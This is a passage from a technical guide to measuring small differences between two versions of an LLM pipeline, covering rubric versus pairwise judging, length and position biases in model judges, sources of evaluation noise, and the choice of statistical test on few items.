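The rubric's win rate is how often the higher-level answer scored higher, with ties counting as half. The pairwise comparisons did better than the rubric on both main measures, by 0.758 in rank correlation (95% confidence interval 0.494 to 1.021) and by 0.127 in win rate (0.067 to 0.186).

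There was no general ceiling effect. The lawyers' rubric scores covered the whole range of achievable points, but little of that variation followed the intended quality of the answers. A team that checked only the headroom would have found nothing wrong. On individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons between quality levels were ties. The excellent answer earned more points than the intermediate one in 14.1% of cases, the same in 75.4% and fewer in 10.5%.

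In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 criteria matched one of the six qualities that the prompt had varied, so the rubrics did cover relevant qualities. But most of those 67 criteria concerned completeness, which leaves few to measure differences in judgement or nuance.

With GPT-5.4 as the judge, two opposing trends nearly cancelled out in the total score. The average points awarded rose from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 9.9 for good and 10.3 for excellent ones, but deductions for errors and other faults also grew, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, leaving net scores of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. When *JudgmentBench* left out the deductions, the share of tasks on which the excellent level outscored the intermediate one rose from 37% to 83%. The same change made little difference to the lawyers' scores. A team whose rubric includes penalties should still check points and deductions separately, since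 a flat total can mean that answers gained both strengths and faults.

### Why pooling widens the gap

The win rate was 0.669 for the lawyers' pairwise comparisons and 0.542 for their rubric scores. The rank correlations of 0.908 and 0.150 make the gap look much larger, as though the lawyers nearly always chose correctly and their rubric scores were almost worthless. This is partly because guessing gives a rank correlation of 0 on average but a win rate of 0.5. Per judgment, the comparisons covered 34% of the distance from guessing to perfection and the rubric 8%.

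Pooling accounts for much of the rest. *JudgmentBench* calculated the rank correlations after combining all the judgments on a task, using a Bradley-Terry model for the comparisons and average scores for the rubric. Each pair of levels on each task had 17 comparisons on average. If each judgment is independently right with probability 0.669, the majority of 17 is right 93% of the time, compared with 64% if the probability is 0.542. Pooling therefore widens the gap from 13 percentage points to 29.

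The actual results were close to this calculation. Averaged over the three pairs of levels, the pooled comparisons ordered 91% of the tasks correctly and the pooled rubric scores 57%. More graders would not necessarily improve the rubric's accuracy, because if its criteria favour the wrong answer on a task, averaging more scores only makes the wrong order more certain.

A team choosing between two versions also pools judgments across items, so its judge can be useful without being right about every pair. But pooling only cancels errors that vary from one judgment to the next. If all the judges favor long answers, a larger sample will give a more precise estimate that is still biased toward long answers.

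### Length, order and tone

Length is a serious problem for *JudgmentBench* itself, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. A judge who always picked the longer answer would have scored far better than the lawyers did. Claude Opus 4.8's 0.890 win rate as a judge is therefore hard to interpret, since much of it may come from favoring longer answers.

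In a follow-up experiment, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer was unchanged, but Claude had rewritten the weaker one, aiming to make it longer than the excellent answer by as many words as it had originally been shorter. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

To separate length from everything else, the study assumed that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else that matters. If L is the contribution of length and Q the contribution of all other differences, then

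win rate before = 0.5 + Q + L

win rate after = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these equations gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, with a confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

Some of the 66% of the advantage attributed to the length component, L, may reflect real quality rather than bias. A longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and a lawyer could reasonably prefer it for that. The rewritten answers may also have gained useful analysis along with the extra words. Still, without the length component, the excellent answers would have won only 57.0% of these comparisons, not far above the rubric's 54.2% on the full data set. The follow-up did not repeat the rubric scoring, so it is unclear how much of the comparisons' advantage over the rubric would remain if length were equal.

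*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with model judges. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, that share fell to 57%.

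Newer judges may treat length differently. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded answers without improving them. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padded answers, whereas all five 2026 language models they tested penalized padding, even when the padded answer was the better one. A team therefore can't assume that length helps the new version until it has checked how its own judge treats length.

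The order of the answers matters most when they are close in quality. In the length-controlled comparisons by Zarei and colleagues, reversing the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges usually favoured the summary printed next to the article, whether it came first or second. In contrast, Lukassen and colleagues found that with the 2026 models as judges, swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same prompt did. For two judges from 2024, the differences were 37 and 21 per 100.

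The two studies used different judges, and the summaries were nearly paraphrases of each other, so position could affect the choice more. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 model judges, also found large differences. The first position's share of wins deviated from one half by 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points.

An order effect is particularly harmful if the new version always appears in the same place. Suppose the two versions are equally good, but the judge automatically picks the first answer in 30% of pairs and judges the rest on content. If the new version always comes first, it wins that 30% plus half of the remaining 70%, for a total of 65%, the same win rate as in the running example. With balanced order, it would win 50%. But balancing doesn't recover the judgments decided by position, so a true win rate of 65% would appear as 60.5%.

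Tone can sway a judge as well. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two answers a model judge preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts. The rewrites reversed about 35% of the pairwise preferences but only 9% of those based on separate scores.

Separate scores often tie, but they can still detect a clear fault. When Tripathi and colleagues compared answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well, separate scores tied on 85–93% of pairs. The judges called a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons, although the prompt allowed one. When one answer broke a formatting instruction, separate scoring still usually ranked it lower, even after a rewrite had made it more assertive, while pairwise accuracy fell sharply. This suggests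 that separate scores don't resist distractions only because they hardly react to anything. It is good evidence for using them on faults that someone can check, but weaker evidence about subtle improvements. The judges were also open models from 2024 with 3 to 72 billion parameters, though Lukassen and colleagues found that sensitivity to emotional tone had not weakened in the 2026 judges.

### When averages and win rates point the wrong way

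Rubric averages have a further weakness that does not depend on any bias. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, proved that averaging ratings can reverse a person's true preference. Suppose that someone values answers on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and gives a rating by rounding up to the next whole number. With three invented items, the result could be:

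| Item | Old quality | Old rating | New quality | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 4 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 4 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Mean | 3.43 | 4.33 | 3.93 | 4.00 |

The new version is better by 0.50 on average and wins two of the three comparisons, but its mean rating is 0.33 lower. Rounding raised the old version's mean by 0.90 and the new version's by 0.07. The mean ratings put the versions in the wrong order whenever the difference between these two increases is larger than the true gain.

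Rounding can distort the difference by at most one level, so it can reverse only small improvements. A reversal also requires the two versions' quality to be distributed differently around the boundaries between levels. In the worked model, the whole distribution shifts upwards, so the mean score always rises with quality.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested ratings in practice by asking 90 crowdworkers to judge stories by four sizes of GPT-3 and by human writers. Earlier research led them to expect five results, such as a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one. Averaging ratings on a 1-to-5 scale confirmed only two of these. All five appeared when the workers read several stories from each source and then estimated the probability that one source was the better writer.

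Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also object to win rates, so that successful method used judgments of whole systems rather than of single pairs of answers. A system can win more than half of the comparisons and still be the worse choice if it sometimes fails catastrophically. For example, a new medical assistant might explain things slightly better on 38 of 40 questions and recommend a dangerous dose on the other two. Its win rate would be 95%, because a narrow win counts as much as a disastrous loss. A rubric with several levels for safety would show two large falls. In the running example, all four falls were of one point, so the scores show no sign of such a failure on these items.

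### Checks on a win rate

The easiest check is to run every pair through the judge in both orders. Gondara and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and gave each side half a point if the verdict changed. Another useful check is to give the judge two copies of the same answer, because any preference must then come from position. Two of their judges correctly returned a tie on 95.8% and 99.6% of such pairs. The third did so on only 42.3% and usually picked the first copy.

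Whether to allow ties is less clear. Without a tie option, a judge with no preference must still pick a winner, but with one, a judge may call a tie to avoid a difficult decision. In *GenArena* (2026), a benchmark for image generation, a model judge called a tie on nearly 40% of the pairs in which people saw a clear winner. Its accuracy on those pairs was 54.9% with a tie option and 83.9% without one. People also disagree about when to call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements between human annotators were cases in which one called a tie and another picked a winner.

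With a model judge, a team can present each pair in both orders, require a choice each time, and count conflicting verdicts as ties. This identifies pairs that are too close to call without letting the judge default to a tie. Human judges usually see each pair only once, so they need a tie option.

The team should decide in advance how to count ties. If 40 comparisons produce 13 wins, 7 losses and 20 ties, the win rate is 65% without the ties and 57.5% if each tie counts as half a win. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties are most common when two models are nearly equal, so dropping them makes a small difference look easier to detect than it is. Reporting all three counts lets readers see how much the ties affect the result.

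To check for length effects, a team can first split its existing comparisons by which answer was longer. Suppose that in the running example the new version won 22 of the 30 items on which its answer was longer (73%), but only 4 of the 10 on which it was shorter (40%). Much of its overall 65% win rate might then depend on length. This is only a preliminary check, because the items that get longer answers may differ in other ways.

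A stronger check is to compare the answers again at equal length. Asking the model for a word count is often not enough. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 60% for one model to 7% for another. Their program counted the words and sent each draft back with the size of the error until it fit. Shortening an answer can remove useful content, though, so a lower win rate at equal length doesn't prove that users were wrong to prefer the longer version.

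Asking judges for reasons and allowing ties can make their verdicts more stable. Zarei and colleagues had judges write an analysis of both summaries on each criterion before choosing, and also offered an "equal" option. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%, compared with judging each criterion without either. Adding only one of them sometimes increased disagreement. But even with both changes, the same summary won in both orders in only 9–29% of criterion-level comparisons, while 51–67% were ties both times. The study had no human ratings, so it shows that the judges became more consistent, but not that they became more accurate.

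Asking judges for reasons can also help a team learn what the preferences are about, although a model's stated reason may not be the one that decided its choice. Judges should give their reasons without knowing which version is new. The team can then sort the reasons for wins on items with tied rubric scores. If judges often mention a quality that no criterion covers, such as a worksheet that is ready to print, the team has a candidate for a new criterion. If they mostly praise answers for being "thorough" or "detailed", the team should compare those reasons with the results of the length check. The team should also check claims that an answer is more accurate against the facts, because a preference alone cannot establish accuracy.

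## Measuring where the noise comes from

If the team in the running example repeated its evaluation from scratch, it would almost certainly get a delta other than 0.075. Four things could turn out differently:

- The items, because the team could have picked another 40 prompts.
- The answers, because a language model usually writes something different each time it gets the same prompt.
- The grades, because a judge may give the same answer a 4 on one reading and a 5 on the next.
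- The judge, because another person or model might be stricter or care about different things.

A single run of the evaluation mixes all four sources of noise. A team that knows how large each one is can tell whether to spend its next hour writing items, generating answers or setting up another judge.

### Items and answers

Miller writes the score on item i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. Here xᵢ is the average score that the pipeline would get on the item over endless attempts, so it depends on how hard the item is for that pipeline. The other part, εᵢ, is the luck of a single attempt. It averages zero and has a variance of σᵢ². The variance of the mean score is then

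Var(mean) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x) is how much the items in the wider population differ in difficulty, E[σ²] is the variance of the luck averaged over items, and n is the number of items. If a judge does the scoring, the luck includes both the answer and the grade. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two terms data noise and prediction noise. (This is not the Wang of the lesson-planning study.)

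Adding items shrinks both terms. Answering each item K times and averaging the scores shrinks only the luck term, from E[σ²] to E[σ²]/K. Miller works through the case where each answer is either right or wrong and the chance x of a right answer is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 across items. Var(x) is then 1/12, and E[σ²], the average of x(1 − x), is 1/6.

| Answers per item | Var(x) + E[σ²]/K | Cut in variance |
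|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | none |
| 2 | 1/6 | one third |
| 4 | 1/8 | one half |
| 6 | 1/9 | five ninths |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | two thirds |

A second answer to every item cuts the variance by a third, whereas the same number of extra answers on new items would have cut it by half. More generally, *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a fixed number of answers, the variance is lowest with as many different items as possible and one answer to each. Repeats make sense when new items are expensive or have run out.

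For a delta, the difficulty that both versions share drops out. What remains of the item term is the variance of the true gain from item to item, which Miller calls ω². Each version then adds its own luck:

Var(delta) = (ω² + σ²ₒ/K + σ²ₙ/K) / n

Miller sets ω² to 1/9 and each version's luck to 1/6, with 198 items. Going from one answer per item to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Unlimited answers would only bring it down to 6.6. A set of about 609 items with one answer each would do as well as ten answers to each of the 198, with less than a third as many answers to generate. (Miller attributes the 1/9 to a correlation of 0.5 between the versions, which is a slip. Pairing at that correlation removes half the variance, not a third, so ω² would be 1/12 and the two figures 12.9 and 6.8.)

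Repeats help more in a comparison than the first example suggests. Wang measured both kinds of noise on more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger after subtracting item by item, because language models tend to do badly on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by about 8 points for p < .05 with one answer per problem, but only 2 to 4 points after averaging over many answers. Two versions of one pipeline are probably more alike than two separate models, so ω² should be smaller still and repeats more useful. However, Wang's data are all right-or-wrong scores, and rubric scores may behave differently.

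Repeating the same prompts does not reduce ω². If the 40 prompts happen to favor the new version, sampling a hundred answers to each will still show an advantage that would not appear on other prompts. For the same reason, a team that gets nearly the same delta in five runs of its evaluation can't use that agreement to estimate the data noise.

### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, which seems to remove chance variation without repeated runs.

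Miller's example uses true-or-false questions with the same uniform spread of difficulty. At temperature zero, the model always answers a question correctly if it would otherwise do so more than half the time, and always answers incorrectly if not. The luck term falls from 1/6 to zero, but Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4 because the model is now certain to get each item either right or wrong. The total is still 1/4, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it.

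Wang found the same tradeoff on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, but total noise was similar at both temperatures.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the chance of a right answer ranges evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, the average is 67%, but at temperature zero the model gets 75% of the questions right. If a team's users receive answers at the higher temperature, a test at zero measures a different pipeline from the one they use. Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work in which computing infrastructure alone gave accuracy a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points at that setting.

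### Items that come in groups

Dividing by n assumes that the team drew every item independently. Evaluation sets often break this assumption by including several questions about one document or several turns from one conversation. If the pipeline misreads a contract, it may fail all four questions about that contract, and those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

The remedy is a clustered standard error. It starts from the ordinary one and adds a term for every two items in the same group, namely the product of their distances from the overall mean:

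SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same group. If items in a group tend to score high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If their scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller calculated clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so its 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10.

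When comparing two versions, the team should apply the formula to the paired differences. The ordinary standard error of the delta in the running example is 0.083. Suppose the 40 items came from ten documents, four from each, and the differences on any two items from the same document had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would then be 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as large. The standard error would rise to 0.11, as if the team had only 21 independent items. With so few documents, the clustered estimate would be rough.

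Repeated answers to the same item also form a cluster, so three answers to each of 40 items are not 120 independent results. The team should average the three scores for each item and work with the 40 averages.

### A judge that disagrees with itself

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had each of three open models judge the same material three times with identical settings. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases when choosing the better of two conversations. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports more consistent verdicts, with judges agreeing with themselves 86% of the time at a temperature of 1.0 and with each other 76% of the time.

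This kind of noise averages out over items and over repeated gradings. Setting the judge's temperature to zero only hides it. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had three judges look for factual inconsistencies in summaries, Qwen 3's accuracy was 79.4% in a single run, 80.6% with a majority vote over three runs, and 79.2% with the randomness turned off. The other two judges showed the same pattern, gaining 2.3 and 2.5 points from the vote.

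A judge that gives the same scores every time may still grade poorly. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which the judge gave 20 answers the same scores on both runs. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, as it would have been for any judge that repeated its scores, however poor they were. Caching can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. Anand found that a service between the evaluation and the judge had stored earlier responses and returned them again, so 99.8% of the repeated gradings were identical to the byte. A team that sees no variation should check for caching before concluding that the judge is consistent.

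### Severity, and when it cancels

Judges also differ in how strict they are. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference scores, and the strictest averaged 189 below. All 12 judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so a team that chose its judge by correlation would not notice the difference in strictness.

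The human scores came from essay-correction websites that do not document their raters, so the spread between judges is firmer than any one judge's distance from the human standard. For comparison, two trained people who graded a set of English essays differed in their averages by about 1% of the score range, while the models' averages on the same sets were 15 to 33% of the range apart. (That compares the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of people. Measured by standard deviation, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much.)

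Repeated grading doesn't correct a judge's severity. For nine of the 12 judges, one grading was reproducible enough by the usual standard, and the other three needed two. But their averages converged on scores that were too high or too low.

Most of this error may not affect the difference between two versions' scores. A judge who takes half a point off every answer lowers both versions equally, so the difference stays the same. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models to rate language learners, counts a uniform shift as part of the absolute error but not the relative error, which covers only what changes the order of the answers. A comparison between versions needs only the relative error to be small.

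The shift cancels only if the same judge grades both versions, and a newer version of the same model may grade differently. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models as judges, and severity changed in all five. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, equivalent to about 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, or seven times the delta in the running example. A team that graded its old answers in spring and its new ones in autumn could miss a real gain, or measure one that didn't exist, because the provider had updated the judge. The safe course is to grade both sets of answers together. If that is impossible, the team can have the judge regrade a fixed set of old answers each time. In Sunkavalli's data, regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes with a probability of at least 86%, but the smallest change, 19 points, needed about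 100 essays.

A judge can also be harsher on some answers than on others, and then its severity doesn't cancel out of the comparison. Zhu and colleagues had five models judge one another's answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations graded from 1 to 10. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen tied at 8.02. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, Gemini scored 8.68 and Qwen 5.99. The difference between the two systems was therefore 0 or 2.69, depending on the judge. The small Qwen judge's preference for its own answers probably explains part of this, so a team that swaps the model inside its pipeline should avoid using either the old or the new model as the judge.

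In Anand's analysis, judges' disagreement about particular systems adds a variance of σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ, where nⱼ is the number of judges, so adding items does not reduce it. On the four sets of items, a single judge could not have detected differences smaller than 0.40 to 1.09 points on a 0–5 scale, even with unlimited items. Intervals that accounted only for the choice of items were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

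Those figures probably overstate the problem for two versions of one pipeline. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak one, and the 42 systems ranged from 2024 models to the newest ones, which gave the judges more to disagree about. The team also needs to include the extra variance term only if it wants to claim that other judges would find the same gain, not just that this judge scores the new version higher. The narrower claim is rarely the interesting one, though, because the team's users are not that judge.

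A team can use several judges without collecting more grades. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges, so that each answer gets one grade and every judge grades an equal share. They tested this on repeated small samples from their MT-Bench data, with five grades per conversation. The top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of samples with a single judge, 27% with all five judges grading one answer, and 20% with rotation over five answers. To use rotation for a delta, the team should send both versions' answers to an item to the same judge, so that the judge's severity still cancels within the item.

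### The order of the score options

A rubric prompt usually lists the score levels with a description of each, which turns grading into a multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of that list matters. They gave six open models the same five-level rubric in ten orders, with each score appearing in each position twice. A model that ignored position would choose each position 20% of the time.

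On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score listed last 31.4% of the time and the score listed first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. A team that lists 5 last and uses a judge like Gemma may get more fives than the answers deserve, and part of its ceiling effect would then come from the layout of the prompt.

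When one prompt asked for several scores at once, moving a criterion up or down the list also changed its mean score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Most of this shift should cancel out if the team grades both versions with the same prompt. It won't cancel out if the team adds or reorders criteria after grading the old answers, so any edit to the rubric means grading both versions again.

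Repeating the grading in one fixed order hardly helps, since the judge makes the same error each time. Xu and colleagues measured how much averaging the gradings improved the match with human scores. Ten gradings in the usual order gave 8% of the improvement from ten balanced orders, while three different orders gave 70% and five gave 87%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. The benefit was clearest for strongly biased judges. Telling the judges to ignore the order changed almost nothing, but adding a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

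### A pilot that measures all four

The sizes of these sources of noise vary too much between evaluations for a team to rely on estimates from another one. Messing analysed a safety benchmark of 141 items and found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%, and repeated calls for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, differences between items accounted for about 80%. Both analyses cover the variance in a score rather than in the difference between two versions, but Messing recommends a small pilot that varies everything at once because of this contrast between the benchmarks.

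For two versions of a pipeline, a pilot can work as follows:

1. The judge grades each answer three times, with caching off. The variance of the three grades, averaged over all answers, is the grade noise.
2. Each version answers each item three times. The team averages the grades for each answer and takes the variance of those averages within each item. Subtracting a third of the grade noise leaves the answer noise.
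3. The team calculates the difference between the two versions' averages on each item. The variance of these differences, minus the answer and grade noise that is still in them, estimates ω².
4. Two other judges grade the same answers. If the three deltas differ by more than the grade noise can explain, the choice of judge matters.

The subtractions sometimes give a negative number, which means the noise being estimated is too small for the pilot to detect. Zhu and colleagues set two such estimates to zero. It is also important to calculate the variance within each item, as in the second step, and not just compare the overall means of a few runs. In a simulation by Wang with 100 items and five runs, the estimate from the overall means had about 500 times the variance of the within-item estimate.

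In the running example, the variance of the 40 paired differences is 0.276. Suppose a pilot puts the grade noise at 0.04 and the answer noise at 0.06 for each version. Together the two versions contribute 0.20, which leaves 0.076 for ω². The team can then predict the standard error of the delta under other designs with the same judge:

| Design | Grades per version | Standard error of the delta |
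|---|---|---|
| 40 items, one answer, one grade | 40 | 0.083 |
| 40 items, one answer, three grades | 120 | 0.075 |
| 40 items, three answers, one grade each | 120 | 0.060 |
| 120 items, one answer, one grade | 120 | 0.048 |
| 40 items, unlimited answers and grades | unlimited | 0.044 |

The 120 grades per version can come from regrading the same answers, generating new answers to the same prompts, or adding new prompts. Regrading helps least because it reduces only the noise from grading. Generating new answers also reduces the noise from variation between answers, and adding new prompts reduces both of these and the noise from the choice of prompts. Even with unlimited answers to the original 40 prompts, a delta of 0.075 would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero.

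## Testing a small difference on few items

In the running example, the new version scored 0.075 points higher on average over 40 items. To judge how much of that could be chance, the team uses the 40 paired differences, of which seven are +1, four are −1 and 29 are zero. Their standard deviation is 0.526, so the standard error of the mean difference is 0.526/√40 = 0.083.

A 95% interval extends 2.02 standard errors on either side of the mean. That multiplier comes from Student's t distribution for 40 observations. The more familiar 1.96 assumes the standard deviation is known exactly, but here it is an estimate.

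0.075 ± 2.02 × 0.083 = −0.09 to 0.24

The true change could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a loss of a tenth of a point to a gain of a quarter of a point. A gain that large would use up about 60% of the old version's 0.40 points of headroom, so the flat score doesn't show that the change was trivial.

An exact sign test uses only the direction of each change, not its size. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 4 would occur 55% of the time (p = .55).

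### Why pairing helps

The variance of a difference depends on how closely the two sets of scores move together:

Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old)

In the running example, the two versions' scores have variances of 0.3276 and 0.3487 and a covariance of 0.2000, so the variance of the paired differences is 0.3276 + 0.3487 − 2 × 0.2000 = 0.2763. Without pairing, it would be the sum of the two variances, 0.6763, so pairing removes 59% of it. The correlation between the scores is also 0.59, because the share removed is about the same as the correlation whenever the two variances are about equal.

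With only the two means and their standard errors, an analyst would get a standard error of 0.130 for the delta and an interval from −0.18 to 0.33. An unpaired comparison would need about 98 items per version to match the paired precision. Miller recommends that authors also report the correlation, which lets readers recover the paired standard error from a published summary.

### The preferences are unsettled too

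The judge preferred the new version on 26 of 40 items. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time (p = .08). One more win would have lowered the p-value to .04, and one fewer would have raised it to .15. Swapping the order of the answers reverses enough of judges' verdicts that the conclusion shouldn't depend on a single item.

The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, puts the true win rate between about 50% and 78%. In Thurstone's model, that range corresponds to gains from 0 to 1.1 standard deviations of quality, which includes the rubric's estimate of 0.16.

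The textbook formula, 0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/40), gives an interval of 50.2% to 79.8%. This barely excludes 50%, so a team using it would call the preference significant. But the formula calculates the standard error from the observed win rate, and here that standard error is slightly too small. The Wilson interval is built by testing each candidate win rate with the standard error that rate would imply.

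### Choosing a method when most differences are zero

Several methods suit paired scores, and they treat the 29 zeros differently.

| Method | Result for the delta of 0.075 |
|---|---|
| Paired t interval | −0.09 to 0.24 (p = .37) |
| Bootstrap interval | about −0.08 to 0.23 |
| Sign-flip permutation test | p = .55 |
| Exact sign test or exact McNemar test | p = .55 |
| McNemar mid-p test | p = .39 |
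| Bayesian interval with a uniform prior | about −0.09 to 0.23 |

The paired t interval is useful for estimating the size of the average change. It includes items whose scores did not change, and it assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed. That assumption is reasonable here because the changes are small and fairly balanced, but one very large difference can make the interval unreliable. If all 40 differences were zero, the interval would shrink to a single point at zero, even though scores could still differ on as many as 7% of all possible items.

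If the two versions are interchangeable, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. A sign-flip permutation test therefore flips the signs in every possible combination, or in a large random sample of them, and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) tries every combination for up to 12 items and samples beyond that. Flipping a zero changes nothing, so the running example has only 2¹¹ = 2,048 distinct patterns. Because the nonzero differences are all the same size, the result is identical to that of the sign test.

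McNemar's test is a sign test for scores with two outcomes, such as pass and fail. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which evaluates a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version and drops every case that both models got right or both got wrong. In the running example, the two outcomes could be "scores 5" and "scores below 5". If all seven rises went from below 5 to 5 and all four falls went from 5 to below 5, as assumed earlier, the counts are again 7 and 4. The exact test tends to be conservative with so few cases, so the mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split.

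A bootstrap draws 40 items at random from the original 40, with repeats allowed, and averages their differences. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. With few items, this interval is too narrow. It is about 4% narrower than the t interval at 40 items and 12% narrower at 15.

A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior, an assumption about how plausible each possible value was before the data were seen. The interval in the table uses a uniform prior, which makes every combination of shares for rises, falls and ties equally plausible. The analysis gives an 81% probability that rises are more common than falls, which is how people often misread a p-value. The same method gives a 97% probability that the new version's true win rate is above one half. But a uniform prior makes a win rate of 95% as plausible as one of 52%, which is unrealistic for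 two versions of one pipeline.

The methods agree on the running example because every change is one point. If instead ten scores rose by one point, one fell from 5 to 1, and 29 stayed the same, the delta would be 0.15.

| Test | Uses | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sign test | direction of each change | .01 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | direction, and rank of each change by size | .06 |
| Paired t test | average change | .24 |
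| Sign-flip permutation test | average change | .38 |

The sign test gives good evidence that the new version scores higher more often, but the tests of the average don't settle whether those gains outweigh an occasional very bad result. A team should choose the test that matches its question before it sees the results, because picking the smallest of four p-values would produce too many false positives. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark for engineering problems, compares models with a bootstrap interval and a permutation test, and uses McNemar and Wilcoxon tests as checks.

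Crowded scores also limit what a sign test can detect. If at least 35 of 40 items tie, the test cannot reach .05, because even five rises and no falls give p = .06. With 11 changes, at least ten must go the same way to reach .05.

The ties still help estimate the size of the difference. If the same seven rises and four falls had come from 400 items, the sign test would again give p = .55, but the t interval would run from −0.01 to 0.02. The team would have good evidence that any average change in score is tiny.

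### Do small evaluations need special intervals?

The t interval and the textbook formula for win rates rely on the central limit theorem (CLT). Under this theorem, the average of many independent scores is roughly normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the individual scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that specialised evaluations usually have too few items for this approximation to hold.

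They tested this on simulated right-or-wrong scores, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each one they generated 200 data sets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less often than their label stated.

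The problem is worst when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 98% answers every question correctly in 13% of 100-question samples. In those samples, the estimated standard error is zero and the confidence interval contains only 100%. A strong pipeline tested on an easy set has much the same problem.

For a single accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, both of which contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. For two models on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. It draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior, weights each by how well it predicts the observed counts (both right, both wrong, only one right), and takes the interval from the weighted draws.

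In the paper's main paired simulation, every non-Bayesian method performed poorly on small sets. But the simulation drew the two models' accuracies independently, so they differed by 33 percentage points on average, far more than two versions of one pipeline usually do. When both models had the same accuracy, paired Bayesian and central limit theorem intervals had very similar coverage. The paper's warning therefore applies least when the true difference is close to zero.

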